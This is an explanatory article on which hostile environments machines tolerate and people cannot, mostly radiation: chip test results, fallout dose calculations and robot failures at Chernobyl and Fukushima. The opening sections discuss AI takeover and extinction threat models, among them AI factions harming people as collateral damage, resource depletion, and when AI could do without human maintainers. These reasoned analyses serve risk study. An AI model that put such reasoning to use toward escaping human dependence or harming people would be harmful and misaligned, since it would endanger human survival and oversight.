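# Hostile environments that machines can tolerate and humans cannot survive

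## In what sense can machines survive where people cannot?

People need air with enough oxygen, drinkable water, food, and moderate temperatures. Computers and robots need electricity, a way to shed heat, and spare parts. Some places, such as the ocean floor and the surface of Mars, are therefore deadly to people but tolerable for machines.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argue that people need such specific conditions to survive, compared with machines, that most possible future states of the Earth would kill everyone. The danger would be greater if powerful AI systems, or groups of them, went to war over conflicting goals. They might do damage that their own machines could withstand and people could not, killing people as collateral damage.

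### The Human Fragility Argument

Critch and Krueger call their reasoning the Human Fragility Argument. It has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People survive only under highly specific conditions. The list covers oxygen, liquid water, air and water free of poisons, radiation, air pressure, temperature, and complex food that a person can digest. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
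2. Some future AI technology could be "prepotent". Its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has changed it so far, farming and industry included, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if all of them agreed to try.
3. Such changes might do no fatal harm at first. Many of them, compounded over time, would push at least one of the conditions out of range.
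4. Any particular path to that result is unlikely. The conditions are many, though, so the chance that some path leads there is much higher.

A prepotent AI that nobody had tried to make safe would probably leave the Earth in a state that people could not survive.

A simple calculation shows how much the fourth premise contributes. Suppose that each of the seven conditions had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing. The chance that at least one failed would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the total would be lower if the same events tended to spoil several conditions together. But the same calculation applies to anything with a long list of needs, including a data centre. The argument compares the two lists only in its first premise, so the comparison depends on that premise.

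Engineers can design a machine that tolerates Mars, but that doesn't show that other machines would. The rover Curiosity, which landed there in 2012 and was still driving more than a decade later, runs on a radiation-hardened processor with a clock speed of about 200 megahertz, a small fraction of an ordinary phone's. An AI faction would depend on the machines it had, and today's data centres, power lines and factories are in places where people live, because people built them and work in them.

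Critch and Krueger also concede that people can visit the ocean floor and space, so long as machines keep conditions safe for the body. Crews have lived on the International Space Station since November 2000. A chip in a data centre also depends on shelter, where other machines supply cooled and filtered air. A fair comparison therefore shelters both the person and the computer, or neither. If both are sheltered, the questions are how many people the shelter can hold, for how long, and what supplies they need.

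The word "most" in the conclusion is harder to defend. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent AI with an arbitrarily generated planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But the Earth's future is not a random draw, since it starts from a habitable state and changes from there. They accept that the outcome depends on which AI systems people build, and that careful, coordinated work would improve the odds. They decline to say by how much, because no rigorous theory of global human safety exists. The argument is therefore a good reason to compare human and machine tolerances for each hazard, but a poor basis for estimating probabilities.

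### Resources critical to people and not to machines

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. In the main one, companies automate their management and then their workforce, and come to trade mostly with one another. Their facilities become so well defended, and so entangled with people's basic needs, that nobody can shut them down. Resources "critical to human survival but non-critical to machines", such as arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, then gradually run out.

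In a faster version that comes closer to war, three networks of self-building factories divide the Earth into sectors, and each fortifies its own sector for a future conflict with the other two. The same three resources run out at the end.

The list appears in a parenthesis, followed by an ellipsis, in a piece of fiction written to make a different point about competition, but its claim can still be tested. People certainly need all three resources. It is much less obvious that machines need none of them. A chip doesn't use oxygen, for instance, but furnaces and engines use it to burn fuel. Whether AI systems would let such resources run out is a separate question about their motives.

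Critch's *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) later gave a parallel list of industries that serve people and not machines: healthcare, agriculture, food science, education, entertainment and environmental restoration. He expects a fully automated economy to let these industries decline, and pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict to kill the people who remain. Here too the doubtful entry is the one closest to the physical world, environmental restoration. An economy of machines could plainly do without schools, but it is less clear that it could stop keeping rivers clean if its factories used the water.

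### What a human body needs

The body's requirements differ enormously in how long a person can go without them. The figures below are round ones for healthy adults.

| Need | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Oxygen | A person breathing gas with no oxygen faints within about 20 seconds. Lasting brain damage begins after roughly five minutes, and death follows soon after. |
| Air pressure | Below about 6 per cent of sea-level pressure, water boils at body temperature. Fainting takes some 15 seconds and death a few minutes. |
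| Air free of poisons | Carbon monoxide at 1 per cent of the air kills within minutes. Weaker concentrations take hours. |
| Tolerable temperature | Extreme heat kills within hours. Water near freezing usually kills within an hour or two. |
| Drinkable water | Death comes after about three days to a week, and sooner in heat. |
| Food | Death comes after weeks. The ten men who died in the Irish hunger strike of 1981 lasted between 46 and 73 days on water and salt. |
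| Low radiation | A single large dose kills over days to weeks. |

The slow entries leave time to open a store or reach a shelter, but with the fast ones, a person without a mask or sealed room at hand when the air turns bad will not get to one in time.

The need for food makes people dependent on other living things. The body cannot make nine of the amino acids in its proteins, or most of its vitamins, so it gets them from plants, animals and microbes. This is why Critch's list includes farmland.

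By the same measure, a computer looks worse than a person. A server that loses its electricity stops in about a fiftieth of a second, faster than any cause of death in the table kills a person. But stopping does the server no harm. Someone can switch it on again a year later with its stored data intact, whereas a person who has gone five minutes without oxygen cannot be revived a year later. A machine can therefore survive in two senses, by continuing to work or by remaining fit to restart, and a claim that machines "survive" a disaster can be true in only one of them.

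### Four levels of machine

"Machine" covers things with very different tolerances. It helps to keep four of them apart:

- the component, such as a processor or a memory chip;
- the running facility, meaning a data centre together with its power and cooling;
- the robot, which adds motors, gears, batteries and cameras, and often works without a building around it;
- machine industry, the whole chain of mines, power plants and factories that makes and replaces the other three.

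When a storm brings down a data centre's power lines, batteries supply power for some minutes, and diesel generators then take over for as long as the fuel lasts, typically a day or a few days. When the fuel runs out, the data centre stops computing, and any AI system running there stops too. The chips have survived in the sense that they are undamaged, but they are useless unless someone repairs the lines.

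A facility can also tolerate surroundings that its own components could not. Dust or damp would ruin a chip in the open air, but the same chip works for years inside a building that keeps both out. Machine industry can lose any number of chips and carry on, provided that it can make more. We can therefore infer little about one level from a test at another until we know what each level supplies to the others.

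Machine industry has the most needs, and at present it also needs people. Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone, meaning AI systems that, together with chips, power, factories and robots, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Just to stay powered, they would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and build new power plants. Cotra says that AI systems clearly cannot do this today and that they rely on a power grid maintained by people.

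For now, machine industry therefore depends indirectly on everything in the table of human needs. If a hazard killed the technicians but left the equipment untouched, the equipment would still stop later, when something broke. Cotra argues that this gives AI systems a motive not to kill everyone before they are self-sufficient, because they would fail too. The Sociable's account of a 2025 report on AI and extinction by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, lists the ability to operate without human maintainers among four things an AI would need to threaten humanity with extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer argued that killing everyone "wouldn't be that easy".

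People disagree about how long machines will depend on humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median guess was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never come.

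### Enduring, repairing and replacing

A thing can outlast a hazard in three ways. It can endure, meaning it keeps working through the exposure. It can repair the damage or be repaired by something else. Or it can be replaced with a new one.

A human body tolerates little but can repair much of its own damage. Lee points out that a cut finger heals, and that a body with the right food and water can work for decades. Replacing a worker takes about twenty years. A good chip tolerates a great deal, but neither it nor a robot's worn elbow joint heals, so a person or another robot has to reach the damage with the right part. Factories can replace a machine quickly, but only while they are running.

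A machine that breaks down often may still be adequate if repair and replacement are cheap enough. Lee grants that if AI systems needed only a thousand humanoid robots, they could get by with ones that broke down every week. But he thinks they would need far more, spread across mines, forests and telephone poles around the world. Ten million robots that each failed weekly would need about a thousand repairs a minute.

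Roughly, a fleet of robots can maintain itself only if each robot does at least as much work before it fails as it takes to repair it. Let T be the hours a robot works before it fails, and R the hours of robot labour needed to return it to service, including the labour for spare parts. The share of the fleet's work left for other tasks is 1 − R/T. If a robot fails every 168 hours and each repair takes 24 hours of labour, 86 per cent remains. If dust or radiation shortened the working life to 30 hours, 20 per cent would remain, and at 24 hours nothing would. A hazard can therefore wipe out a fleet without destroying any robot outright, if it wears robots out faster than they can repair each other. Nobody knows what R would be for a self-maintaining fleet, since none exists.

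The condition affects robots most, because they have to go where the damage is. For a chip in a sealed hall, endurance matters most, and the later stages matter only when spares run low.

### Units of radiation

Doctors and electronics engineers use different units for radiation, so comparing its effects on bodies and chips takes some care. Ionizing radiation, such as gamma rays and fast particles, knocks electrons out of atoms. The gray (Gy) measures how much of its energy a material absorbs, with one gray equal to one joule per kilogram. That is only enough to warm water by about a quarter of a thousandth of a degree Celsius. The harm comes from broken molecules in living cells and, in a chip, from electric charge trapped in the insulating layers.

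Engineers who test electronics often use an older unit, the rad. One gray (Gy) is 100 rad, so a chip that its maker rates at 100 krad (100,000 rad) can absorb 1,000 Gy. The energy that the same gamma rays deposit in silicon and in flesh differs by only about a tenth, which is too little to affect a comparison between them.

The sievert (Sv) applies only to people. It is the dose in grays multiplied by a factor for how much biological harm the type of radiation does. The factor is 20 for alpha particles (the heavy, slow particles that some radioactive materials emit) and 1 for gamma rays, so for gamma rays a sievert and a gray are about equal. The factors come from studies of long-term cancer risk, so specialists prefer the gray for doses large enough to kill within weeks.

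Instruments usually report a dose rate, in grays or sieverts per hour. The total dose is the rate multiplied by the time, so 20 hours at 0.5 Gy per hour gives 10 Gy, or 1 krad. For a person, the rate matters as well as the total, because cells can repair part of the damage if the dose arrives slowly over months. A chip recovers much less, so the total dose is usually the more important figure for it.

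## How much radiation kills a person, and how much stops a computer?

A single dose of about 4 Gy kills roughly half of people who get no medical care. Most ordinary chips still work after 50 Gy, and one desktop processor passed its tests after 170,000 Gy. The gap between people and a whole computer is much narrower, because some memory modules have failed at 11 Gy. Shelter can also reduce a person's dose enough to offset this difference.

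### What a lethal dose does to the body

At these doses radiation kills mainly by stopping cells from dividing, so it does the most harm to tissues that renew themselves fastest. The bone marrow makes the white blood cells that fight infection and the platelets that stop bleeding, and both last only days in the blood. After a dose of a few gray, the marrow stops making enough of them. The person vomits within hours, then often feels better for a week or more while the existing cells run out. Infection and bleeding follow, and most deaths occur within two months. Doctors call this illness acute radiation sickness.

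Larger doses kill faster. Above roughly 10 Gy the lining of the gut breaks down as well, and death usually comes within two weeks. Above about 50 Gy the brain and the circulation fail within days.

The median lethal dose is the dose that kills half of a group within a set time, usually 60 days. For healthy adults without treatment, the usual estimate is 3.5 to 4.5 Gy, though published figures range from about 2.5 to 5 Gy. These estimates are imprecise because they come from accidents, the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and animal experiments.

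Antibiotics and blood transfusions raise the median lethal dose. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, doctors confirmed acute radiation sickness in 134 plant and emergency workers. It killed none of the 41 patients who received up to about 2 Gy, one of the 50 who received 2.2 to 4.1 Gy, seven of the 22 who received 4.2 to 6.4 Gy, and 20 of the 21 who received more. These deaths suggest a median lethal dose of around 6 Gy with hospital care, although many of the patients also had severe skin burns. The untreated figure would be a better guide after a war that closed the hospitals.

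### How radiation wears out a transistor

Radiation can damage a chip even though a chip has no cells to kill. Damage from trapped charge builds up with the total ionizing dose, which is the radiation energy the chip has absorbed over its life. A single particle can also upset a circuit in an instant. *Radiation Hardened Electronics Destined for Severe Nuclear Reactor Environments* (Holbert and Clark, 2016) compares the first kind of damage to wear on a tyre's tread and the second to a puncture by a nail.

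A transistor is a switch that lets current flow through silicon when the voltage on the gate above it passes a threshold. A layer of silicon dioxide, the gate oxide, insulates the gate from the silicon. Radiation passing through this oxide knocks electrons loose, and each one leaves behind a positive charge called a hole. Some electrons drop back into holes. The others quickly escape the oxide, but many of the holes, which move more slowly, stay trapped in it.

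The trapped holes act on the silicon like a positive gate voltage. This lowers the threshold of n-type transistors, which a positive voltage switches on, and after a high enough dose they leak current when they should be off. The chip draws more and more power, and eventually its circuits stop working. P-type transistors, which a negative voltage switches on, instead become harder to switch on, which usually does little harm.

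Radiation shifts the threshold more in a transistor with a thicker oxide, because it produces more holes there and each hole has a larger effect when the gate is further away. The shift is therefore proportional to D × d², where D is the dose and d the thickness. If one hole in ten stays trapped near the silicon, 1,000 Gy would shift the threshold of an old transistor with a 45-nanometre oxide by about 0.75 volts, enough to leave many such transistors permanently on. With a 3.5-nanometre oxide, the shift would be less than 0.005 volts. The real difference is larger, since holes as well as electrons can escape from gate oxides thinner than about 5 nanometres, as Holbert and Clark explain.

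When manufacturers shrank transistors to make chips faster and cheaper, many chips also became more resistant to radiation. The weak spot is now the thicker oxide between neighbouring transistors, where trapped charge lets current leak. Parts that handle higher voltages are also vulnerable because they keep thicker gate oxides. Flash memory, for example, which stores data without power, needs a charge pump to raise the voltage for writing, and this circuit is often the first to fail.

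Switching a chip off can protect it, because the voltage in a working chip pulls electrons and holes apart before they can recombine, leaving more holes behind. Casey, Wyrwas and Austin (2022), in *Recent Radiation Test Results on COTS AI Edge Processing ASICs*, exposed small Google AI chips to gamma rays at a NASA laboratory. All six powered chips worked at 250 Gy and had failed by 300 Gy. The six unpowered ones still worked at 600 Gy and had failed by 750 Gy. But when Casey and colleagues tested an Intel AI device in the same way, three of the six unpowered units failed at 200 Gy, before any of the powered ones.

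### What engineers found when they tested chips

LaBel, Carts and colleagues (2013) exposed four ordinary AMD desktop processors to gamma rays in tests for NASA and the US Navy. The doses ranged from 10,000 to 170,000 Gy, and all four processors passed every stress test afterwards. Most earlier processors had tolerated far less radiation. An Intel 386 failed at 50 to 75 Gy in a 1993 test, and a Pentium III failed at about 5,000 Gy in 2000.

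The components around the AMD processors fared much worse, despite being shielded. Memory modules failed, the weakest at 11 Gy. A fan degraded at about 40 Gy, and one motherboard failed at 97 Gy. The experimenters had to keep moving the irradiated processors to fresh boards to continue the test.

Newer processors aren't always more resistant to radiation. Malinda (2019), in *Characterisation of Single Event Effects and Total Ionising Dose Effects*, tested an Intel Atom, a low-power processor, on a single-board computer. It began to leak current at about 200 Gy and failed completely at about 320 Gy. Other parts of the board may have contributed, which is a common difficulty with such tests.

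*Radiation Effects and COTS Parts in SmallSats* (Sinclair and Dyer, 2013) gives a rule of thumb for ordinary commercial parts. Most tolerate 50 Gy and many tolerate 200 Gy or more, but some fail before 10 Gy, and nobody can tell which without testing them. Even a test has limited value, because a manufacturer may change its production process and sell a different chip under the same part number.

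Google tested its Trillium TPU, a data-centre AI chip, in a proton beam to see whether it could work in orbit (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*). The stacked memory beside the processor began to malfunction in stress tests after 20 Gy. The other tests, including one that ran a complete AI model, still worked at 150 Gy, where the experiment ended, though only one chip received that much. Individual protons also caused wrong results at much lower doses but did no lasting damage.

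Other tests of AI hardware fit the same range:

- *Graphics processors.* *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) cites NASA studies in which no commercial graphics processor failed permanently at doses of up to 60 Gy.
- *A rugged AI computer.* The manufacturer Aitech found that its S-A2300 passed all its checks up to 100 Gy, as Oxford (2025) reported in a space news outlet. This is the maker's own test.
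- *An experimental AI accelerator.* Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, gave a small board 184.5 Gy of protons in monitored runs. Its program stopped seven times, and each time the operators got it going again with a restart, a reboot or a power cycle.

The table puts the main results in order of dose.

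| Item | Dose (Gy) | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, untreated | 3.5–4.5 | Half die | |
| Weakest PC memory module | 11 | Failed | LaBel and colleagues |
| Memory of Google's Trillium TPU | 20 | Irregular results | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |
| Most commercial parts | 50 | Still work | Sinclair and Dyer |
| Trillium TPU, complete AI model | 150 | Still worked | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |
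| Small Google AI chip, powered | 300 | Failed | Casey and colleagues |
| Intel Atom | 320 | Failed | Malinda |
| Commercial microcontrollers | Under 1,000 | Failed | Holbert and Clark |
| Hardened microprocessor | 25,000 | Still worked | Holbert and Clark |
| AMD desktop processor | 170,000 | Still worked | LaBel and colleagues |

Some of these tests used protons and others used gamma rays, and most covered only a few samples. The figures can show differences of ten times or more, but smaller differences may mean little.

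### Radiation hardening

Radiation hardening means designing a chip to keep working after a large, known dose. Some manufacturers do this by changing the production process, and Sinclair and Dyer rate the resulting parts at 1,000 Gy to more than 10,000 Gy. Holbert and Clark kept an ordinary process and changed the circuit design instead, and their microprocessor still worked fully after 25,000 Gy. They also built a board of ordinary chips that took turns working, so that each could recover with its power off, and the board lasted beyond 2,000 Gy.

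Hardened chips are expensive and slow to obtain, and Sinclair and Dyer estimate that they are about ten years behind the best commercial ones. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for affordable AI computing in orbit, partly because hardening reduces performance. An AI faction would have the same reasons to fill its data centres with ordinary chips, though it might use hardened ones for a few critical controllers.

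### Two weeks outdoors in fallout

Fallout is radioactive dust that settles after a nuclear explosion. It decays quickly at first. If R₁ is the dose rate one hour after the explosion, a standard rule puts the rate after t hours at R₁ × t^−1.2. The rate falls to about a tenth each time t increases sevenfold. Adding up the rate from time t₁ to time t₂ gives the total dose:

Dose = 5 R₁ (t₁^−0.2 − t₂^−0.2)

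If the dose rate at one hour is 1 Gy per hour, someone who stayed outdoors from then until the end of the second week, at 336 hours, would receive 5 × (1 − 336^−0.2), or about 3.4 Gy, since 336^−0.2 is about 0.31. More than two-thirds of that dose would arrive on the first day.

That is close to the median lethal dose, but the person would be more likely to survive than to die. The bone marrow receives about 70 per cent of the dose in the surrounding air because the rest of the body shields it, and cells can repair some of the damage over two weeks. Many people would fall ill and some would die. The rate at one hour would have to be roughly 1.5 to 2 Gy per hour to kill about half of those outdoors.

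A computer in the same place would also receive 3.4 Gy, less than a third of the dose that broke the weakest memory module. Even if it stayed there for years, the formula gives a total dose of no more than 5 Gy. For the two-week dose to reach 50 Gy, the rate at one hour would have to be nearly 15 Gy per hour. So if the rate at one hour were between about 2 and 15 Gy per hour, fallout would kill most people in the open but leave most commercial chips working.

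The rule is approximate and applies to bomb fallout during roughly the first six months. Dust from a reactor accident decays more slowly, so machines and people there would keep receiving a substantial dose for much longer.

### The same two weeks in a cellar

Earth and walls absorb gamma rays, so a person indoors receives a smaller dose. The protection factor is the outdoor dose divided by the indoor dose. The cellar of an ordinary house might have a factor of 10, and US civil defence planners once set 40 as the minimum for public fallout shelters. The next table uses the same fallout as before.

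| Where the person spends the two weeks | Dose (Gy) |
|---|---|
| Outdoors throughout | 3.4 |
| Outdoors for three hours, then in the cellar | 1.4 |
| In the cellar until 48 hours after the explosion, then outdoors | 1.0 |
| In the cellar throughout | 0.34 |
| In a shelter with a factor of 40 throughout | 0.09 |

A person in a cellar would receive 0.34 Gy, less than a tenth of the median lethal dose. That is too little to cause acute radiation sickness, though it slightly raises the risk of cancer later in life. The weakest memory module, out in the open, would receive almost a third of the dose that makes it fail, so by this measure the person is safer.

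Moving the computer into the cellar would restore its advantage over people, but this would matter only if fallout were more than ten times heavier, because only then would people in the cellar start to die too. A three-hour delay in reaching shelter raises a person's dose about fourfold.

The calculation counts only radiation from outside the body. People also swallow and breathe in fallout, which adds to their dose, and they need two weeks of clean water and food to stay in the cellar.

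### Cameras, power supplies and repair crews

A computer needs many other parts to run, and each one adds a chance of failure. Sinclair and Dyer give the example of a camera with ten types of chip, each with a 90 per cent chance of surviving a certain dose. The chance that all ten survive is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A data centre contains many more types of chip, in its power supplies, network switches and cooling controls.

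Cameras can also stop producing usable images while their electronics still work, because radiation darkens some kinds of glass. In gamma tests at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 2023, light sensors showed no degradation at 800 Gy. Protons did degrade the same kinds of sensor. They can knock atoms out of place in a crystal, which gamma rays do far less, and *Radiation Effects and Analysis Lessons* (Wyrwas and Wilcox, 2022) lists this as the main cause of damage to light-sensing parts. Fallout gives off mostly gamma rays and electrons, so the gamma result is more relevant here.

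Other sensors can fail by giving false readings. In LaBel and colleagues' test, the readings from the AMD processor's internal thermometer rose steadily as the dose increased, but an infrared thermometer showed that the processor's temperature had barely changed. A data centre that relied on such readings might slow down or shut off a processor that was not overheating.

Power electronics, which convert and switch the electricity supply, have withstood radiation better than memory. Two types of power transistor in NASA's tests showed no degradation at about 600 Gy, and Texas Instruments' *TPS7H6101-SEP Total Ionizing Dose (TID) Radiation Report* (2025) reports that a power part made for space passed at 500 Gy. Ordinary data-centre power supplies may tolerate less. They also depend on small control chips, and commercial microcontrollers failed below 1,000 Gy in Holbert and Clark's tests.

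Radiation exposure among repair crews would be a more immediate problem. If fallout gave 15 Gy per hour an hour after the explosion, an unshielded chip would absorb about 50 Gy in two weeks. After two days, the rate outdoors would still be about 0.14 Gy per hour. American emergency guidance generally limits rescuers to 0.25 Sv, even when they are saving lives, and a worker outside would reach that in less than two hours. The rate would take about 18 days to fall to 0.01 Gy per hour, when a worker could stay outside for about a day before reaching the limit.

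If the power lines had failed, the backup generators would run out of fuel long before a crew could safely spend a full shift on repairs. Robots could do the work instead if their microcontrollers, cameras and motors could withstand the radiation dose.

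## Why did robots fail at Chernobyl and Fukushima?

Radiation destroyed the electronics of some robots at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Others got stuck on rubble, jammed, or lost contact with their operators while their electronics still worked. Journalists have often blamed radiation for all of these losses. In the best-known case, they relied on dose rates that the plant's operator later revised down to about an eighth of the original figures.

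### The roof at Chernobyl, 1986

The explosion of Chernobyl's fourth reactor in April 1986 threw graphite and pieces of nuclear fuel onto the roof of the neighboring third reactor. The technology site Gizmodo reports radiation levels there of 3,000 roentgens per hour, and up to 10,000 in places. One roentgen gives the body about 0.01 Gy, so these levels are about 30 and 100 Gy per hour. At the lower rate, a person would receive a median lethal dose in eight minutes, and a chip that tolerates 50 Gy would last less than two hours.

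Engineers at Chernobyl had few suitable machines to send because there had been little need for radiation-resistant robots until then, according to Hackaday's *The Many Robots That Ventured Into The Chernobyl NPP #4 Reactor* (2023). Valery Legasov, a chemist who helped lead the Soviet response, said that the first robots with reliable electronics could not get over the wreckage, while gamma rays disabled the electronics of those that could. ChernobylX's *Chernobyl Robots* (2021) quotes his remarks, but it comes from a tour company and is a weak source for technical detail.

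At Chernobyl, a radio-controlled Komatsu bulldozer from Japan, built to work underwater, soon stopped working because of radiation, according to ChernobylX. A light robot on the roof had a control cable only 100 metres long. The cable kept tangling in the rubble and was so short that the operator had to stay in a dangerous area, according to Chernobyl Story.

It is less clear why Joker, a West German MF-2 robot, failed. In the usual story, Soviet officials understated the radiation when they requested the robot. ChernobylX rejects part of this, since the robot dated from 1974, and blames control circuits on its underside, which faced the radioactive graphite. The CIA's *Soviet Use of Imported and Domestic Robots for Chernobyl' Cleanup Operations* (1987) instead says that power supply fluctuations burned out the electronics of the robots the West German government had sent. The CIA marked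 this report as not fully evaluated. It also contains a claim that hundreds of clean-up workers received fatal doses, far more than the 28 deaths from acute radiation sickness that doctors recorded.

One of the more successful machines, STR-1, used very little delicate electronics. It was a one-tonne bulldozer whose designers had worked on the Soviet lunar rover Lunokhod 1. They built its control circuits from relays (electromagnetic switches) and put the remaining electronics in a lead-shielded box. It ran on batteries and was controlled by radio, so it needed no cable. STR-1 worked on the roofs from 8 August to 10 October 1986. But *STR-1 Specialized transport robot*, an account based on a 1993 book by its designers, concludes that robots were not decisive in the clearance. People also had to deploy, maintain and recover them.

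At Chernobyl, soldiers did most of the work with shovels. Chernobyl History's *Cleaning of the 3-rd Chernobyl power unit* counts 1,021 of them in September 1986 and another 1,500 in December. Each could stay for up to three minutes. The dose limit was 0.2 Sv, and the average dose was 0.1 Sv. Other accounts, including Herron (2019), give 3,828 men and two-minute shifts. None of these sources is an original record, so the total could be anywhere from about 2,500 to 3,800.

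At 30 Gy per hour, a soldier would reach the 0.2 Sv limit in 24 seconds, so either most of the soldiers kept away from the worst spots or they received higher doses than those recorded.

If the soldiers' average dose was 0.1 Sv, their doses add up to between 250 and 380 Sv. A single robot working at the same speed would have absorbed all of that, which is more than many ordinary chips tolerate, though a radiation-hardened chip could easily tolerate it. People are far more sensitive to radiation, but the army could use them because it had thousands to share the dose.

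### Quince, 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors melted. Japan had developed robots for nuclear accidents after a fatal accident in 1999, but they could not work when the disaster came, according to *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident*. Masashi Goto, a former designer of reactor containment vessels, said that neither the industry nor the government conceded that such an accident could happen (quoted in Fitzpatrick, 2013, *Robots have failed Fukushima Daiichi and Japan*).

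Quince, a 26-kilogram rescue robot on caterpillar tracks, reached the Fukushima plant on 20 June 2011. *Emergency response to the nuclear accident* reports that its developers had found that radio would not work reliably inside the reactor buildings, so they controlled it through a cable. Its first mission ended when it got stuck on a staircase landing. On 20 October it climbed to the top floor of the Unit 2 reactor building, but its cable snagged during the mission and left it stranded on the third floor.

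Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that Quince measured radiation levels of 9 to 40 mSv per hour (0.009 to 0.04 Sv) that day. At the higher rate, the robot would have taken 52 days to absorb 50 Gy, so radiation almost certainly did not stop it.

Radiation did make the loss permanent, because workers could not go upstairs to fetch the robot or replace its cable, as they could have in an ordinary building. At 40 mSv per hour, a worker would receive 50 mSv in 75 minutes, which is the most that Japanese rules normally allow in a year.

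Quince's developers gave its two successors an automatic cable winder and a radio. If one robot lost contact, the other could approach and restart it, according to *New robots to be sent into nuke plant where first failed*.

### Two robots in Unit 1, 2015

In April 2015 the Fukushima plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), sent two robots into the containment vessel of Unit 1, the sealed steel shell around the reactor. Each was about 60 centimetres long and could straighten to pass through a pipe, then fold into a U shape to crawl.

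The first robot entered on 10 April, and its right-hand track caught in a gap between two plates of metal grating. TEPCO's slides *Development of a technology to investigate inside the Reactor Primary Containment Vessel* (2015) include a picture that the stranded robot took on the evening of 12 April. Its camera was still working after a dose of roughly 300 Gy, calculated from the 7 Gy per hour the robot had measured nearby. TEPCO cut the robot's cable on 13 April.

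The second robot completed its survey, but TEPCO abandoned it too. Defense One's *These Robots Are Stranded Inside a Nuclear Disaster* attributes this to radiation damage to the robot's camera. According to TEPCO's slides, however, the camera that degraded was a separate one that watched the robot go in and out, and TEPCO assumed that radiation was the cause. Without that camera, the operators could not check whether the robot had straightened out enough to leave through the pipe, so they parked the robot where it would not block later work.

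### The cleaning robot and Scorpion, 2017

In Unit 2, TEPCO wanted to see the space beneath the reactor vessel, where melted fuel had probably fallen. To get there, a robot had to travel along a rail covered with hardened deposits. On 9 February 2017, TEPCO sent in a cleaning robot with a scraper and a water jet to clear a path for a second robot, Scorpion.

The cleaning robot cleared about one metre of the planned five. After about two hours, the pictures from both cameras became noisy and then went dark (Yamaguchi, 2017, *Cleaner robot pulled from Fukushima reactor due to radiation*, Associated Press). The operators pulled the robot out before they lost control of it. TEPCO (2017) announced that the robot had detected up to 650 Sv per hour, and that its makers had designed it and its cameras to withstand 1,000 Sv in total, or 100 Sv per hour for 10 hours.

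Scorpion followed a week later. It was 54 centimetres long, weighed about 5 kilograms and carried cameras, a thermometer and radiation sensors. It got further than the cleaning robot, but its left track jammed about three metres short of the space beneath the reactor. TEPCO believed that deposits had got into the drive system, according to *Robot stuck in Fukushima No. 2 reactor on 1st try, abandoned*. The company could not rule out radiation as a cause, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The operators cut the cable and left Scorpion beside the rail. Its sensors had recorded 210 Sv per hour.

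### TEPCO's correction

These dose rates, which made news around the world, were wrong. TEPCO had estimated 20 to 40 Gy per hour in the same vessel in 2013, and the large difference led it to check its methods. It published the results of that check in *Internal Exploration of the Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel (PCV)* in July 2017.

The cleaning robot carried no radiation sensor, so TEPCO estimated the dose rate from the bright specks that gamma rays made in its camera's picture. TEPCO counted the pixels brighter than a set threshold and compared the count with tests at known dose rates, but made two errors.

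The first was the brightness threshold for counting pixels, which was 70 in the calibration tests. Staff lowered it to 50 to check the equipment in a place with little radiation, and nobody set it back before the mission. The software then counted faint background noise as radiation.

The second was the radiation source. The calibration tests had used cobalt-60, but most gamma rays inside Unit 2 come from caesium-137, and TEPCO found that caesium produces more image noise at the same dose rate. The table gives the estimates in grays per hour, with the margin of error in brackets.

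| Place and date in 2017 | First estimate | With the right threshold | With the right threshold and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the rail, 26 January | 530 | 170 | 70 (50–90) |
| Rail during cleaning, 9 February | 650 | 180 | 80 (50–100) |
| Scaffolding near the entrance, 26 January | 30 | 10 | Under 10 |
| Beneath the reactor, 30 January | 20 | 10 | Under 10 |

Scorpion's reading of 210 Gy per hour had another cause. It carried four sensors, and TEPCO had used the difference between only two of them to save time. One of the two consistently read too high. The average of all four was about 70 Gy per hour.

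These corrected rates would still kill a person quickly. At 80 Gy per hour, someone would receive a median lethal dose in three minutes.

The correction also makes it less likely that the cleaning robot failed because it reached its radiation limit. Yamaguchi (2017), in *Robot probes show Japan reactor cleanup worse than expected*, reported that the cameras failed when the robot reached its limit of 1,000 Sv. That dose fits two hours at the uncorrected rate, but two hours at the corrected rate of 80 Gy per hour is only 160 Gy, or 100 to 200 Gy with the margin of error.

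TEPCO did not draw this conclusion in its correction, and the estimate is rough because the dose rate varied along the rail and the robot had no sensor to record its total dose. But if it is right, the cameras failed after about a sixth of the dose they were designed for, and many ordinary commercial parts can withstand as much radiation as these cameras did.

### What stopped each robot

The next table uses the corrected dose rates to show how long the machine in each of the five Fukushima cases would have taken to absorb 50 Gy, a dose that most commercial parts tolerate.

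| Robot | What stopped it | Dose rate (Gy per hour) | Time to reach 50 Gy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quince, 2011 | Snagged cable | Up to 0.04 | 52 days or more |
| First robot in Unit 1, 2015 | Track caught in grating | About 7 | 7 hours |
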